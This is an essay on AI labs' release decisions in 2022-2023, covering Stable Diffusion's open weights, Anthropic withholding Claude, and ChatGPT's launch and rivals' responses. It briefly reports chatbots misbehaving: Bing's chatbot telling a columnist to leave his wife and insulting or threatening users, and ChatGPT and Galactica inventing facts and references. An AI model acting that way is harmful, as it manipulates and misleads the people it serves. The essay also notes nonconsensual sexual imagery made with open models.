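A programmer using the name XavierXiao (2022), in *Dreambooth on Stable Diffusion*, rebuilt the method for the public model, explaining that Imagen and its weights were unavailable. The project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub was created on 6 September, 12 days after the paper. The code may not have worked that day, but XavierXiao was already refining the instructions on 9 September, so a working version followed the paper by 12 to 15 days.

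XavierXiao could work so quickly because other people had published most of what the project needed. Ruiz and colleagues had described the method, Stability AI had released the weights, and the developers of Textual Inversion, a similar technique, had shared code that XavierXiao could adapt. The new version took about 15 minutes to train on two professional graphics cards.

In a later version of their paper, Ruiz and colleagues measured how much outsiders lost by not having Imagen. They scored how closely generated pictures resembled the original object or pet, with different real photographs of the same subject scoring 0.774:

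| Method and model | Resemblance to the subject |
|---|---|
| DreamBooth on Imagen | 0.696 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 |
| Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion | 0.569 |

On this measure, DreamBooth improved on the existing public technique by about 0.10, while access to Imagen would have added only about 0.03. The method Google published therefore mattered more than the model it withheld. The test covered only 30 objects and pets, and Imagen may have had a larger advantage at other tasks. Still, a lab that wanted to keep personalised image generation from the public would have needed to withhold the paper.

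### Harms and benefits of publishing the weights

Google's researchers had tested DreamBooth on objects and pets. By 9 September, XavierXiao's instructions included advice on training it with pictures of men and women. Anyone with suitable hardware could now make convincing pictures of a real person from a handful of photographs.

People used Stable Diffusion and fine-tuned copies of it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. DALL-E 2 was much less useful for this, because OpenAI ran it on its own computers, where it blocked adult content and could monitor requests. Anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion could remove its filter, and Stability AI could not withdraw the file. It is hard to say how much abuse the release added, because people had been making pornographic fakes with face-swapping software since at least 2017. But the new tools needed fewer photographs and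 could invent a whole scene.

Artists objected instead to models that copied their styles. Someone used DreamBooth to train one on the work of Hollie Mengert, an illustrator for Disney and Penguin Random House, and shared it online without her permission. Critics had also expected fake pictures of politicians and celebrities, a worry that ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) described four days before Stable Diffusion's public release.

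Stability AI argued that publishing the model would let billions of people create art and let researchers study it under many conditions. The claim about billions of people was advertising, although the public took up the model eagerly. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, thought the crucial difference from DALL-E was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing", so people could run it themselves and use it commercially.

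The research benefit is easier to demonstrate. XavierXiao could test and adapt a Google method that would otherwise have been available only as a description, and Google's researchers later used Stable Diffusion to compare DreamBooth fairly with Textual Inversion. Stability AI could not have published the weights for this research without also making the abuse possible.

### Restraint by some labs only

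Google's refusal to release Imagen kept a comparable image generator from the public for only about three months. After Stable Diffusion's release on 22 August, Google's and OpenAI's rules protected people only from misuse of their own models. Someone who could not make an image with DALL-E 2 under OpenAI's rules could download Stable Diffusion instead, so for the worst uses, the only effective limits were those set by the least restrictive developer with a capable model.

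Stability AI credited ideas from Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but its model, Stable Diffusion, was based mainly on earlier work by researchers in Munich and at the video-software company Runway, and would probably have appeared without them.

An agreement among the few organisations that could afford to train such a model might still have delayed open release considerably, but none existed. Stability AI trained its model on a cluster of 4,000 specialised chips over about a month. Restraint by a single lab also had some value. OpenAI used its months of limited access to improve its filters, which continued to protect people from abuse by its customers.

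By the end of September two competitors had opened image generators to everyone, yet in November Google was still only letting users generate themed cities and dancing monsters. Competition alone had not made Google abandon its caution. One likely reason is that image generators did not threaten Google Search, whereas a popular chatbot might.

Language models were less likely than image generators to spread through free downloads. Stable Diffusion could run on a home graphics card, but a model the size of GPT-3 was far too large for one. A lab withholding a chatbot in late 2022 therefore had less to fear from a free download than from a rival with enough computers to offer its own to the public.

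## Anthropic's decision not to launch Claude in 2022

In the summer of 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, that it could have released to the public. It kept Claude for its own research and launched it on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is the clearest case of a lab giving up an advantage because it feared how rivals would respond to a launch. But nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which first gave this account after ChatGPT had succeeded.

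Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021, led by Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. The founding team had led the training of GPT-3. Jack Clark, another founder, had defended the staged release of GPT-2 as OpenAI's policy director.

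Because Anthropic feared a race, it needed a reason to build leading models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that research on such models might hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but a lab too cautious to build them would be studying systems far behind the best. Training Claude without launching it was a way to study a leading model while limiting that risk, for as long as Anthropic could afford it.

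### A chatbot that 50 people knew well

*Inside Anthropic*, which Perrigo published in Time in 2024 after interviewing Amodei and nine senior employees, is the fullest account. Anthropic had about 50 staff when it finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He knew launching it could make the company rich and famous, but he decided to keep testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, which puts the decision at about the end of August 2022.

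Anthropic said in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. This is compatible with Perrigo's date, since fine-tuning could have taken until the summer. Anthropic launched Claude 10 to 12 months after training that first version, but only six or seven months after Amodei's decision. About half of that shorter period came after ChatGPT's launch, when releasing Claude could no longer have started the race.

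*Anthropic* (Singh, 2026), a retelling for the Indian magazine Open, describes employees debating a launch on Slack. Some wanted to wait because they expected Claude's success to make other labs rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Singh names no source for the debate, and his article appeared just as Anthropic was going public. It is consistent with Perrigo's interviews but is weaker evidence.

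A few outside companies, including DuckDuckGo, Notion and Quora, used Claude before its launch, but it is unclear whether any of these three had it before ChatGPT came out.

### Evidence from 2022 itself

Anthropic did not announce Claude in 2022, so the best evidence of its thinking that year is its research. In February, its researchers warned in a paper on large generative models that the pursuit of profit and prestige would push companies to deploy such models without knowing all their capabilities. They argued that the industry's incentives had to change. Anthropic therefore raised concerns about hasty launches before it had a chatbot to launch, and well before it could have used those concerns to excuse launching second.

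Other papers show that Anthropic had a working assistant. In April it described using people's choices between pairs of replies to train models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. In August its researchers described paying people to provoke such assistants into harmful replies. In December, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, they introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles.

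These papers support Anthropic's claim that it used the time for safety research. They do not record a decision to withhold a product, and a company with no plans to launch anything might have published the same work.

The papers also complicate the idea that Anthropic was trying to avoid speeding up its rivals, because it was fairly open in them about how to build something like Claude, even while it was secretive about Claude itself. Training on human preferences is a large part of what turns a text predictor into a good chatbot. Anthropic acknowledged that the method was commercially valuable and that people in AI safety disputed whether it had been safety research, but maintained that it was. OpenAI had already used the method for InstructGPT, however, so Anthropic's main rival probably learned little from the papers.

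Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, before ChatGPT launched. Branwen understood that the company would build frontier models for safety research but give outsiders only second-best ones, and would wait for another lab to release something better before catching up. He published this account more than a year later, so he may remember the plan as clearer than it was. But he did not work for Anthropic, and his account describes the rule the company seems to have followed with Claude.

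### How Anthropic's reasons changed

Anthropic first explained the decision publicly on 8 March 2023, six days before Claude's launch, in two sentences of a long statement. They appeared in a passage about research that makes models more capable. Anthropic said it generally kept such research private to avoid speeding up progress, and tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. It had therefore prioritized using Claude for safety research over deploying it publicly. It was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

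Anthropic tied the launch to what other companies had released, which suggests that it had not withheld Claude mainly because it needed more testing. If it had, we would expect the launch to depend on test results. The wording implies that Anthropic still thought Claude slightly better than anything the public could use, since it described the gap as smaller, not closed. But Anthropic was also using the statement to justify the launch, because many readers would soon be asking why a company worried about AI was selling a chatbot.

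By 2024, avoiding a race had become the main reason given for not launching Claude. Amodei told Perrigo that he hadn't wanted to push other companies to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, and compared his choice to a prisoner's dilemma. Perrigo also mentions safety testing, but mostly as what Anthropic did with the time. Amodei suspected that he had been right to wait, though he said it was "not totally clear-cut".

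In February 2026, Amodei discussed the decision on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had feared that an early launch would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. Anthropic felt free to launch once another company had, and he thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said it had probably lost Anthropic the lead among consumers.

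The explanations are compatible, because the fear was that labs in a race would test less. But the emphasis changed. In 2023 Anthropic wrote mostly about its own research and did not mention giving anything up. By 2026 Amodei was presenting the delay as a sacrifice, alongside Anthropic's disputes with its chip suppliers and with the US government over AI policy. He had an obvious interest in making the sacrifice sound large. Still, the fear of speeding up other labs appears in every version, and Branwen's recollection suggests that Anthropic had it before ChatGPT.

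In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. The company told investors that it was a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That requirement would permit another decision like the one in 2022, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to making one.

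Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought Anthropic would accept outside evaluators by itself, but would take the other steps to slow development only if the whole industry did. In 2022, however, it had held back Claude on its own. Singh, by contrast, reports that the founders had told investors they were prepared to make one decision again, which in context seems to mean putting caution before a launch. A company can be willing to do this but prefer not to emphasize it while selling shares.

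### Other reasons to wait

Anthropic may also have had practical reasons for not launching. Its 50 employees, most of them researchers, would have had to answer complaints, block abuse and keep the service running. According to Nolan, the company had a safety team before it had a product. It had no established sales operation, and Perrigo describes it as the smallest and least well financed of the frontier labs. Running a chatbot would also have taken computing power that researchers could have used for experiments.

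These problems would have made a large launch difficult, but Anthropic could have started with a small one, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 when it put people on a waiting list and admitted them in batches. Anthropic also had money, having raised $580 million in April 2022 in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A shortage of computers would therefore better explain a small launch than the decision not to launch at all.

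Claude may not have been ready. Models of that period invented facts, and users could talk them into harmful replies. Anthropic's researchers were publishing evidence of such failures. But ChatGPT had similar faults when OpenAI released it, so a lab eager to be first could have launched anyway. The strength of this explanation depends on how much Anthropic improved Claude between August 2022 and its launch in March 2023, and nobody outside the company can compare the two versions.

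The best evidence for these practical explanations is how long Anthropic took to launch Claude after ChatGPT came out. By Amodei's account, the reason for waiting disappeared on 30 November 2022, yet Anthropic did not offer Claude to customers until mid-March 2023 or open its own public chat website until July. A company waiting only on principle should have been able to move faster. Anthropic was probably both unwilling to launch Claude in the summer of 2022 and poorly prepared to do so. If so, Amodei's decision explains only part of the delay, because Anthropic could not have launched on a large scale right away anyway.

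### What the delay cost

Perrigo wrote in 2024 that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Lost sales alone cannot account for that. In late 2025 Fortune reported that Anthropic was heading for annualised revenue of almost $10 billion, more than ten times its 2024 revenue. Its 2024 revenue was therefore under $1 billion, or less than $250 million per quarter on average. As a tiny company selling its first product, Anthropic would have earned a small fraction of that per quarter in 2022.

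Any loss in the billions must come from the consumer market that ChatGPT went on to lead, and its size depends almost entirely on one's assumptions. Nolan reported that Anthropic's market value had fallen close to $1 trillion soon after its shares began trading in November 2026. If an earlier launch would have made the company 1% more valuable, the delay cost its owners about $10 billion. But there is no good way to find out whether the right figure is 1%, 20% or negative.

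Anthropic did so well afterwards that not launching Claude in 2022 may have helped it commercially. Its annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which thought it had gained an edge on OpenAI. By some measures it had already overtaken OpenAI and Google in business use in 2025. Singh suggests that losing the consumer market may have helped. OpenAI had given people a good reason to go to ChatGPT, so Anthropic put Claude into tools they already used for work, such as Notion. Businesses turned out to be very good customers. Anthropic might have won them even if it had launched in 2022, and won consumers as well.

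The delay did not leave Anthropic short of money for long either. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The riskiest moment came much earlier, in November 2022, when FTX collapsed 19 days before ChatGPT's launch and left Anthropic with a bankrupt backer and no public product to show new investors.

What Anthropic expected to lose by not launching Claude is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than what it actually lost. Nobody in August 2022 could have known how popular ChatGPT would become. Amodei could reasonably expect a successful launch to bring attention, customers and easier fundraising, which is a lot for a start-up to turn down, but he was not knowingly giving up the position that OpenAI has held since. People writing after ChatGPT's success tend to credit him with turning down more than he could have foreseen.

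### A signal that few people saw

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used Claude's delay as an example in the CSET brief on costly signals. They wanted to help policymakers tell which countries and companies mean what they say about AI. Of the brief's four types of signal, they treated the delay as an instalment cost:

| Type of signal | How the sender pays | Claude's delay |
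|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It makes a public commitment and loses standing if it breaks it | Anthropic made no public commitment about Claude in 2022 |
| Sunk cost | It pays from the start, for example by building testing facilities | Anthropic had paid to train Claude, but it would have done so for a launch too |
| Instalment cost | It pays in the future, for example through continuing inspections | Anthropic gave up revenue that it would have earned later |
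| Reducible cost | It pays at the start but can earn the money back | Anthropic gained a reputation for caution that may have helped its business |

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued that Anthropic had given up future revenue to encourage responsible norms in the industry, and did not expect to recover it through a larger market share. They contrasted this with OpenAI's "system card", which described GPT-4's risks and the company's work to reduce them. They considered the card a less successful signal, partly because ChatGPT's launch had appeared to make other companies rush and cut corners. They argued that Anthropic, by waiting until a rival had launched a similar product, had shown that it wanted to avoid causing such a rush.

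Toner was on OpenAI's board when she helped write the brief. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which relays reporting from The New Yorker, describes how the brief led to a confrontation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman then allegedly tried to have her removed. The board dismissed him in November 2023, he returned four and a half days later, and Toner lost her seat. Her praise for Anthropic is more credible because Anthropic competed with the company she helped oversee, but the main public evidence for the delay was still Anthropic's own statement.

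A more basic problem with the analysis is that a signal needs someone to receive it. In the summer of 2022, the public and most policymakers did not know that Claude existed, so they could not have learned anything from Anthropic's decision not to release it. Rivals may have known more, and one theory holds that news of Claude led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT sooner. If so, OpenAI saw a competitor with a good chatbot, not one showing restraint. To persuade rivals to hold back as well, Anthropic would have had to tell them that it was withholding Claude and under what conditions it would continue to do so.

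Claude's delay also fits CSET's definition of a costly signal poorly, because that definition requires the sender to lose something by failing to follow through. Anthropic had made no public promise, and launching early would have brought it money and customers, which it gave up by waiting. The delay is still evidence of sincerity, but of the kind one gets from learning how someone behaved in private.

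The delay became a signal in March 2023, when Anthropic told people about it, and from then on it clearly worked. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money and fame, and trusted Amodei's warnings more than those of other executives. By then, though, Anthropic had already borne the cost of the delay, and the reputation was useful to it. Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic was essentially betting that safer technology would make more money. If that bet is right, the delay looks more like a reducible cost, one that the sender can recover, than the instalment cost that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner considered it to be.

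CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional, that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that it matters how and through which channels someone reveals a capability. Claude's delay illustrates all three. Anthropic may not have meant it as a signal, people disagree about what it cost, and the news came out in a company statement the week before a product launch.

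### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Some people who followed Anthropic believed that Claude's delay was part of a standing commitment never to release a model better than those the public could already use. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had made such a commitment. Branwen had understood much the same in October 2022, and a critic of the company later reported that a former FTX executive had too.

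Others besides investors believed this too. In an online discussion of Anthropic's statement in March 2023, one participant recalled an employee explaining that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. Anthropic's releases were consistent with this for a year. Claude and Claude 2 were weaker than GPT-4, although Claude 2 could take in much more text at once. This doesn't establish that Anthropic was holding back, because the models would also have been weaker if it had tried its hardest to beat GPT-4 and failed.

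In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable public model, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. People who believed Anthropic had committed to staying behind the frontier concluded that it had broken that commitment or dropped it without telling anyone. Several employees replied that there had never been a commitment, and that staying behind the frontier had been more like a working priority at the time. Others who had known the company since its early days said they had never heard of such a promise before Claude 3 came out.

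Sceptics also thought the promise would have made no commercial sense, because Anthropic would have been asking investors for enormous sums while undertaking never to sell a product much better than its main competitor's. Branwen argued that training costs might leave room for only two leading companies, and that the second could do very well by keeping its best model in reserve. Newcomers would know that it could release that model at any time, so they would not spend the billions needed to compete. This shows that the policy could have been profitable, but not that Anthropic told its investors about it.

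The public documents support the employees. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology, but it did not say that it would always let others go first. It planned instead to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic later adopted such limits as its Responsible Scaling Policy, and they depend on how dangerous a model is, not on what competitors have released.

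Amodei's private statements are harder to dismiss, because Moskovitz and Branwen were both well informed and formed similar impressions. Most likely, staying behind the public frontier was Anthropic's real strategy in 2022 and 2023, and Amodei described it without making clear that it might change. That is less serious than breaking a promise, but someone who invested partly because of what he said could still fairly complain. Anthropic could have avoided much of the quarrel by announcing in March 2024 that its approach to releases had changed and explaining why.

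Amodei later called the delay a "one-time overhang" on Kamath's podcast, meaning that Claude's abilities had existed for a while before the public could use them. This suggests that he did not regard the delay as a lasting rule. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had lost some of the trust the delay had earned. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had set out to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and remained true to that vision.

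## The ChatGPT launch and how rivals responded

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, and Anthropic lost its chance to go first. Anyone could register on a web page and use it for free. OpenAI called it a research preview and told its staff not to present it as a product launch, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a summary of an Atlantic article from the chatbot's third anniversary.

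### An older model in a new form

ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI (2022) described the method in its launch post. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI combined these with the examples it had used for InstructGPT, rewritten as dialogue, and fine-tuned the model to imitate both.

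Next, OpenAI took messages that the chatbot had written to trainers, generated several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give replies scores that matched the rankings. In the InstructGPT method, if two replies have scores a and b, the estimated chance that a person prefers the one scoring a is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the chatbot's weights so that its replies scored higher, and repeated the process several times.

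Little about ChatGPT was new. OpenAI said it trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that in the same week OpenAI gave API customers davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained on human feedback. DeepMind had recently presented Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from human feedback and could check facts on the internet. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that ChatGPT could not check facts online.

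Training on dialogue did make a difference. OpenAI asked InstructGPT and ChatGPT about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to the country. ChatGPT could also answer follow-up questions and refuse some harmful requests.

But the bigger change was in who could use the technology. Developers already had GPT-3.5 through the API. From 30 November, people could use the technology without programming, paying or knowing how to write prompts that a text predictor would continue usefully.

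OpenAI openly acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers, changed its answer when a user reworded the question, and guessed what people meant instead of asking. The false answers were hard to fix for three reasons. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check replies against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered. And training it to imitate people taught it to base answers on their knowledge, which could differ from the information the model had learned. Google had kept LaMDA private because of much the same faults.

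### GPT-4 waits until March

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it already had a better model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022. Before releasing GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, OpenAI had outside experts try to make it fail and fine-tuned it to refuse more harmful requests and make fewer factual errors. In its announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said this work took six months and drew on lessons from ChatGPT as well as from the experts.

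OpenAI also said in GPT-4's system card that it had spent six months on safety work (eight in another version of the card) partly because of "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would speed up a race between labs and lower safety standards. Expert forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI did not wait another six months. It remarked that quiet announcements have limited effect when people can easily try a new ability, which had been true of ChatGPT.

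This is unusually direct evidence that a lab considered how its timing would affect competitors. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because OpenAI itself had set off most of the acceleration while it was holding GPT-4 back.

People outside OpenAI also used GPT-4 before its official release. Microsoft tested it on users of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which relays an investigation The New Yorker published in April 2026. Bing's chatbot ran on GPT-4 from its first preview in February 2023, but Microsoft confirmed this only on the day of the official release, five weeks later.

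### Why OpenAI launched in November

OpenAI came close to dropping ChatGPT. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that a team began building it in early 2022 to improve the company's language models, since conversation would supply constant feedback. Early testers did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the data to train them.

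OpenAI shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022 but changed its mind in November, after the expert versions had failed to catch on inside the company and Stable Diffusion and similar tools had raised public interest in AI, according to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025). John Schulman, a co-founder, had argued for keeping the chatbot broad, and some of the team wanted to wait and build it on GPT-4, according to interviews by The Verge that TechYes (2024) reproduced. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release it at all (relayed in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*).

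In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, and they launched ChatGPT 13 days later, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* in Khaleej Times. The article is a reprint of an early February 2023 New York Times column that drew on current and former employees.

#### Low expectations

Strong evidence suggests that OpenAI expected only modest use. Employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quotes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody there had been "that enamored by it". Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement. The betting pool and the plain launch support these accounts, though executives of a suddenly famous company may enjoy telling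 a story of accidental success. Low expectations explain why OpenAI took so few precautions, but not why it hurried.

#### Feedback for GPT-4

In its launch post, OpenAI asked for feedback and offered up to $500 in API credits for useful reports, so this motive was on record from the day of the launch. According to the New York Times column, executives also reasoned that feedback on an older model could help improve the new one. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted feedback, but that motive alone doesn't explain why it didn't wait until January.

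#### Fear of a rival

Some OpenAI executives worried that competitors would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, according to people with knowledge of the company. This is the best explanation of the two-week deadline. The column that reported it appeared only two months after the launch, when employees had little reason to invent a motive that made the company look rash. However, its sources were anonymous, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment.

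The column does not name the competitor. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was building a chatbot. A later Atlantic article also reported that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market. OpenAI probably feared being second. It is plausible that it feared Anthropic in particular, but the evidence for that comes from one publication's unnamed sources.

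#### A look at Claude

There is much less evidence that OpenAI's staff had seen Claude or heard about it in some detail. In an online discussion of Anthropic's policy, one participant guessed that somebody had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude, and that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely as a result. The participant named no witness and thought the theory about 30% likely.

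The dates count against the strong version of this theory, that Claude prompted OpenAI to build ChatGPT. OpenAI was already building its chatbot in early 2022, and Anthropic trained the first version of Claude that spring. News of Claude could still have influenced OpenAI's decision in November to release the chatbot it had been holding back. A rumour would have been enough, even if nobody at OpenAI had seen the model.

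#### Money

Kahn notes that a cynic might connect the launch with the large funding round OpenAI was raising at the time. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence. It needed the money, since it was projecting a loss of $544.5 million for 2022 on revenue of just under $30 million. But OpenAI expected fewer than 100,000 users, so it can hardly have counted on them to impress investors, and no one has produced a document linking the launch to the funding round.

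Fear of a rival and a wish for feedback explain most of what OpenAI did. Altman has since defended the launch on broader grounds. The 2023 profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* reports that he has no regrets and considers the release a great public service. He may well believe this, but he is judging the launch by how it turned out.

### Galactica, two weeks earlier

On 15 November Meta had put a demonstration of a language model called Galactica on the web. Meta had trained it on scientific papers and textbooks and advertised it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users soon got it to produce fluent, authoritative-sounding nonsense with invented references, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

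ChatGPT also made up facts and references, yet the public loved it. The companies' different promises probably explain much of the difference. Meta had promised help with science, where a false citation is about the worst mistake a tool can make. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a model to converse with, warned users about likely errors, and had trained it to decline some requests. People could also enjoy ChatGPT's poems and recipes without caring whether every fact was right. Nobody ran an experiment to separate these causes, and luck may have played some part.

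Galactica's failure made OpenAI's team more nervous, according to The Verge's interviews. It also makes Google's caution look more reasonable than it did a month later, because in mid-November 2022 the last large company to release an unreliable language model had had to withdraw it within a week.

### Four months of responses

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
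| By 5 December | More than 1 million people have tried it |
| December | Google reportedly declares a "code red" |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly up to $10 billion |
| 6 February | Google announces Bard and opens it to selected testers |
| 7 February | Microsoft previews a chatbot in Bing |
| 17 February | Microsoft restricts the length of Bing's conversations |
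| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic offers Claude to customers |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |

Within five days, ChatGPT had ten times as many users as the highest bet in OpenAI's pool. In December, Brockman tweeted that it had reached 2 million users. Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth. User figures for the end of January conflict. Two people with knowledge of OpenAI's numbers told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day. The more commonly repeated figure, 100 million users in two months, comes from an outside estimate based on web traffic.

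*Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, lists later totals from OpenAI of 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 1.2 billion by September 2026.

#### Google

Google declared an internal "code red" over the threat to its search business and fast-tracked a range of AI products in response. Search accounted for about 60% of Google's income, according to Kahn. Google had more than 90% of the search market and Bing had about 3%, so Microsoft could take risks with search that Google could not.

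In early February Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that the public would be able to use its latest language models "very soon". *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that he announced Bard within a week. He promised general access in the coming weeks and roughly kept to that. But an advertisement for Bard showed it wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value on 8 February.

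#### Microsoft

Microsoft announced its chatbot the day after Bard and admitted users from a waiting list. Microsoft said the chatbot ran on a "next-generation OpenAI model", which it called Prometheus, according to KubeDojo's *The Product Shock*. The chatbot could search the web, but it became erratic in long conversations. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Other users published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Ten days after the preview began, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model. The company began relaxing the limits within days.

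Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016, but it kept Bing's chatbot running and fixed it in public. Once several companies were competing for the same users, the risk of embarrassment was no longer enough reason for a company to go without a chatbot.

#### The money

Microsoft's investment brought its total commitment to OpenAI to $13 billion. According to documents Kahn saw, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered that sum, then 49% until it had made $92 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the two companies both wanted to "democratize" AI. Fortune (2023) judged that OpenAI was in effect handing over control until it earned enough to pay Microsoft back.

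OpenAI had been raising money before the launch, so ChatGPT was not the only cause of this deal, but it changed what investors thought they were buying. OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. BuzzFeed's share price more than doubled when it agreed to use OpenAI's technology for quizzes and lists. Anthropic had held back to avoid a race, but the race soon helped it raise about $300 million from Google.

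Microsoft benefited financially from the arrangement. Its revenue connected with OpenAI totaled more than $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire. A later agreement gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI.

### The reviews that companies shortened

OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board, which was supposed to keep the company to its mission. Helen Toner, then a director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto reported from the trial that Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman was not open with the board, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the ChatGPT launch among the things he failed to disclose.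 Particle News' *Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman misled her on safety review* adds that Shivon Zilis, also on the board at the time, criticised the launch because the board had not been told.

These accounts are consistent. Two of the witnesses had voted to dismiss Altman, which gave them reason to stress his failings but little reason to invent this one. The accounts do not establish that OpenAI broke a rule. The launch post describes ChatGPT as the latest step in a series of releases, and customers were already using GPT-3.5, so executives may have thought the board had nothing to decide. The Atlantic reported that even some employees in safety roles did not notice the launch.

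A clearer breach involved GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review systems before release. By The New Yorker's account, Microsoft ran the Indian test in 2022 without that board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, and McCauley heard about it informally after an OpenAI board meeting. The magazine drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, so its report is fairly strong. Madhyamam Online gives only the year of the test, so it is unclear whether the test was connected to ChatGPT's launch.

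A third dispute dates from a year after the launch. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had not told the truth about whether a new model needed to go before the safety board. Musk's lawyer identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's statement is first-hand and under oath, but the identification of the model is an allegation by one side in a lawsuit.

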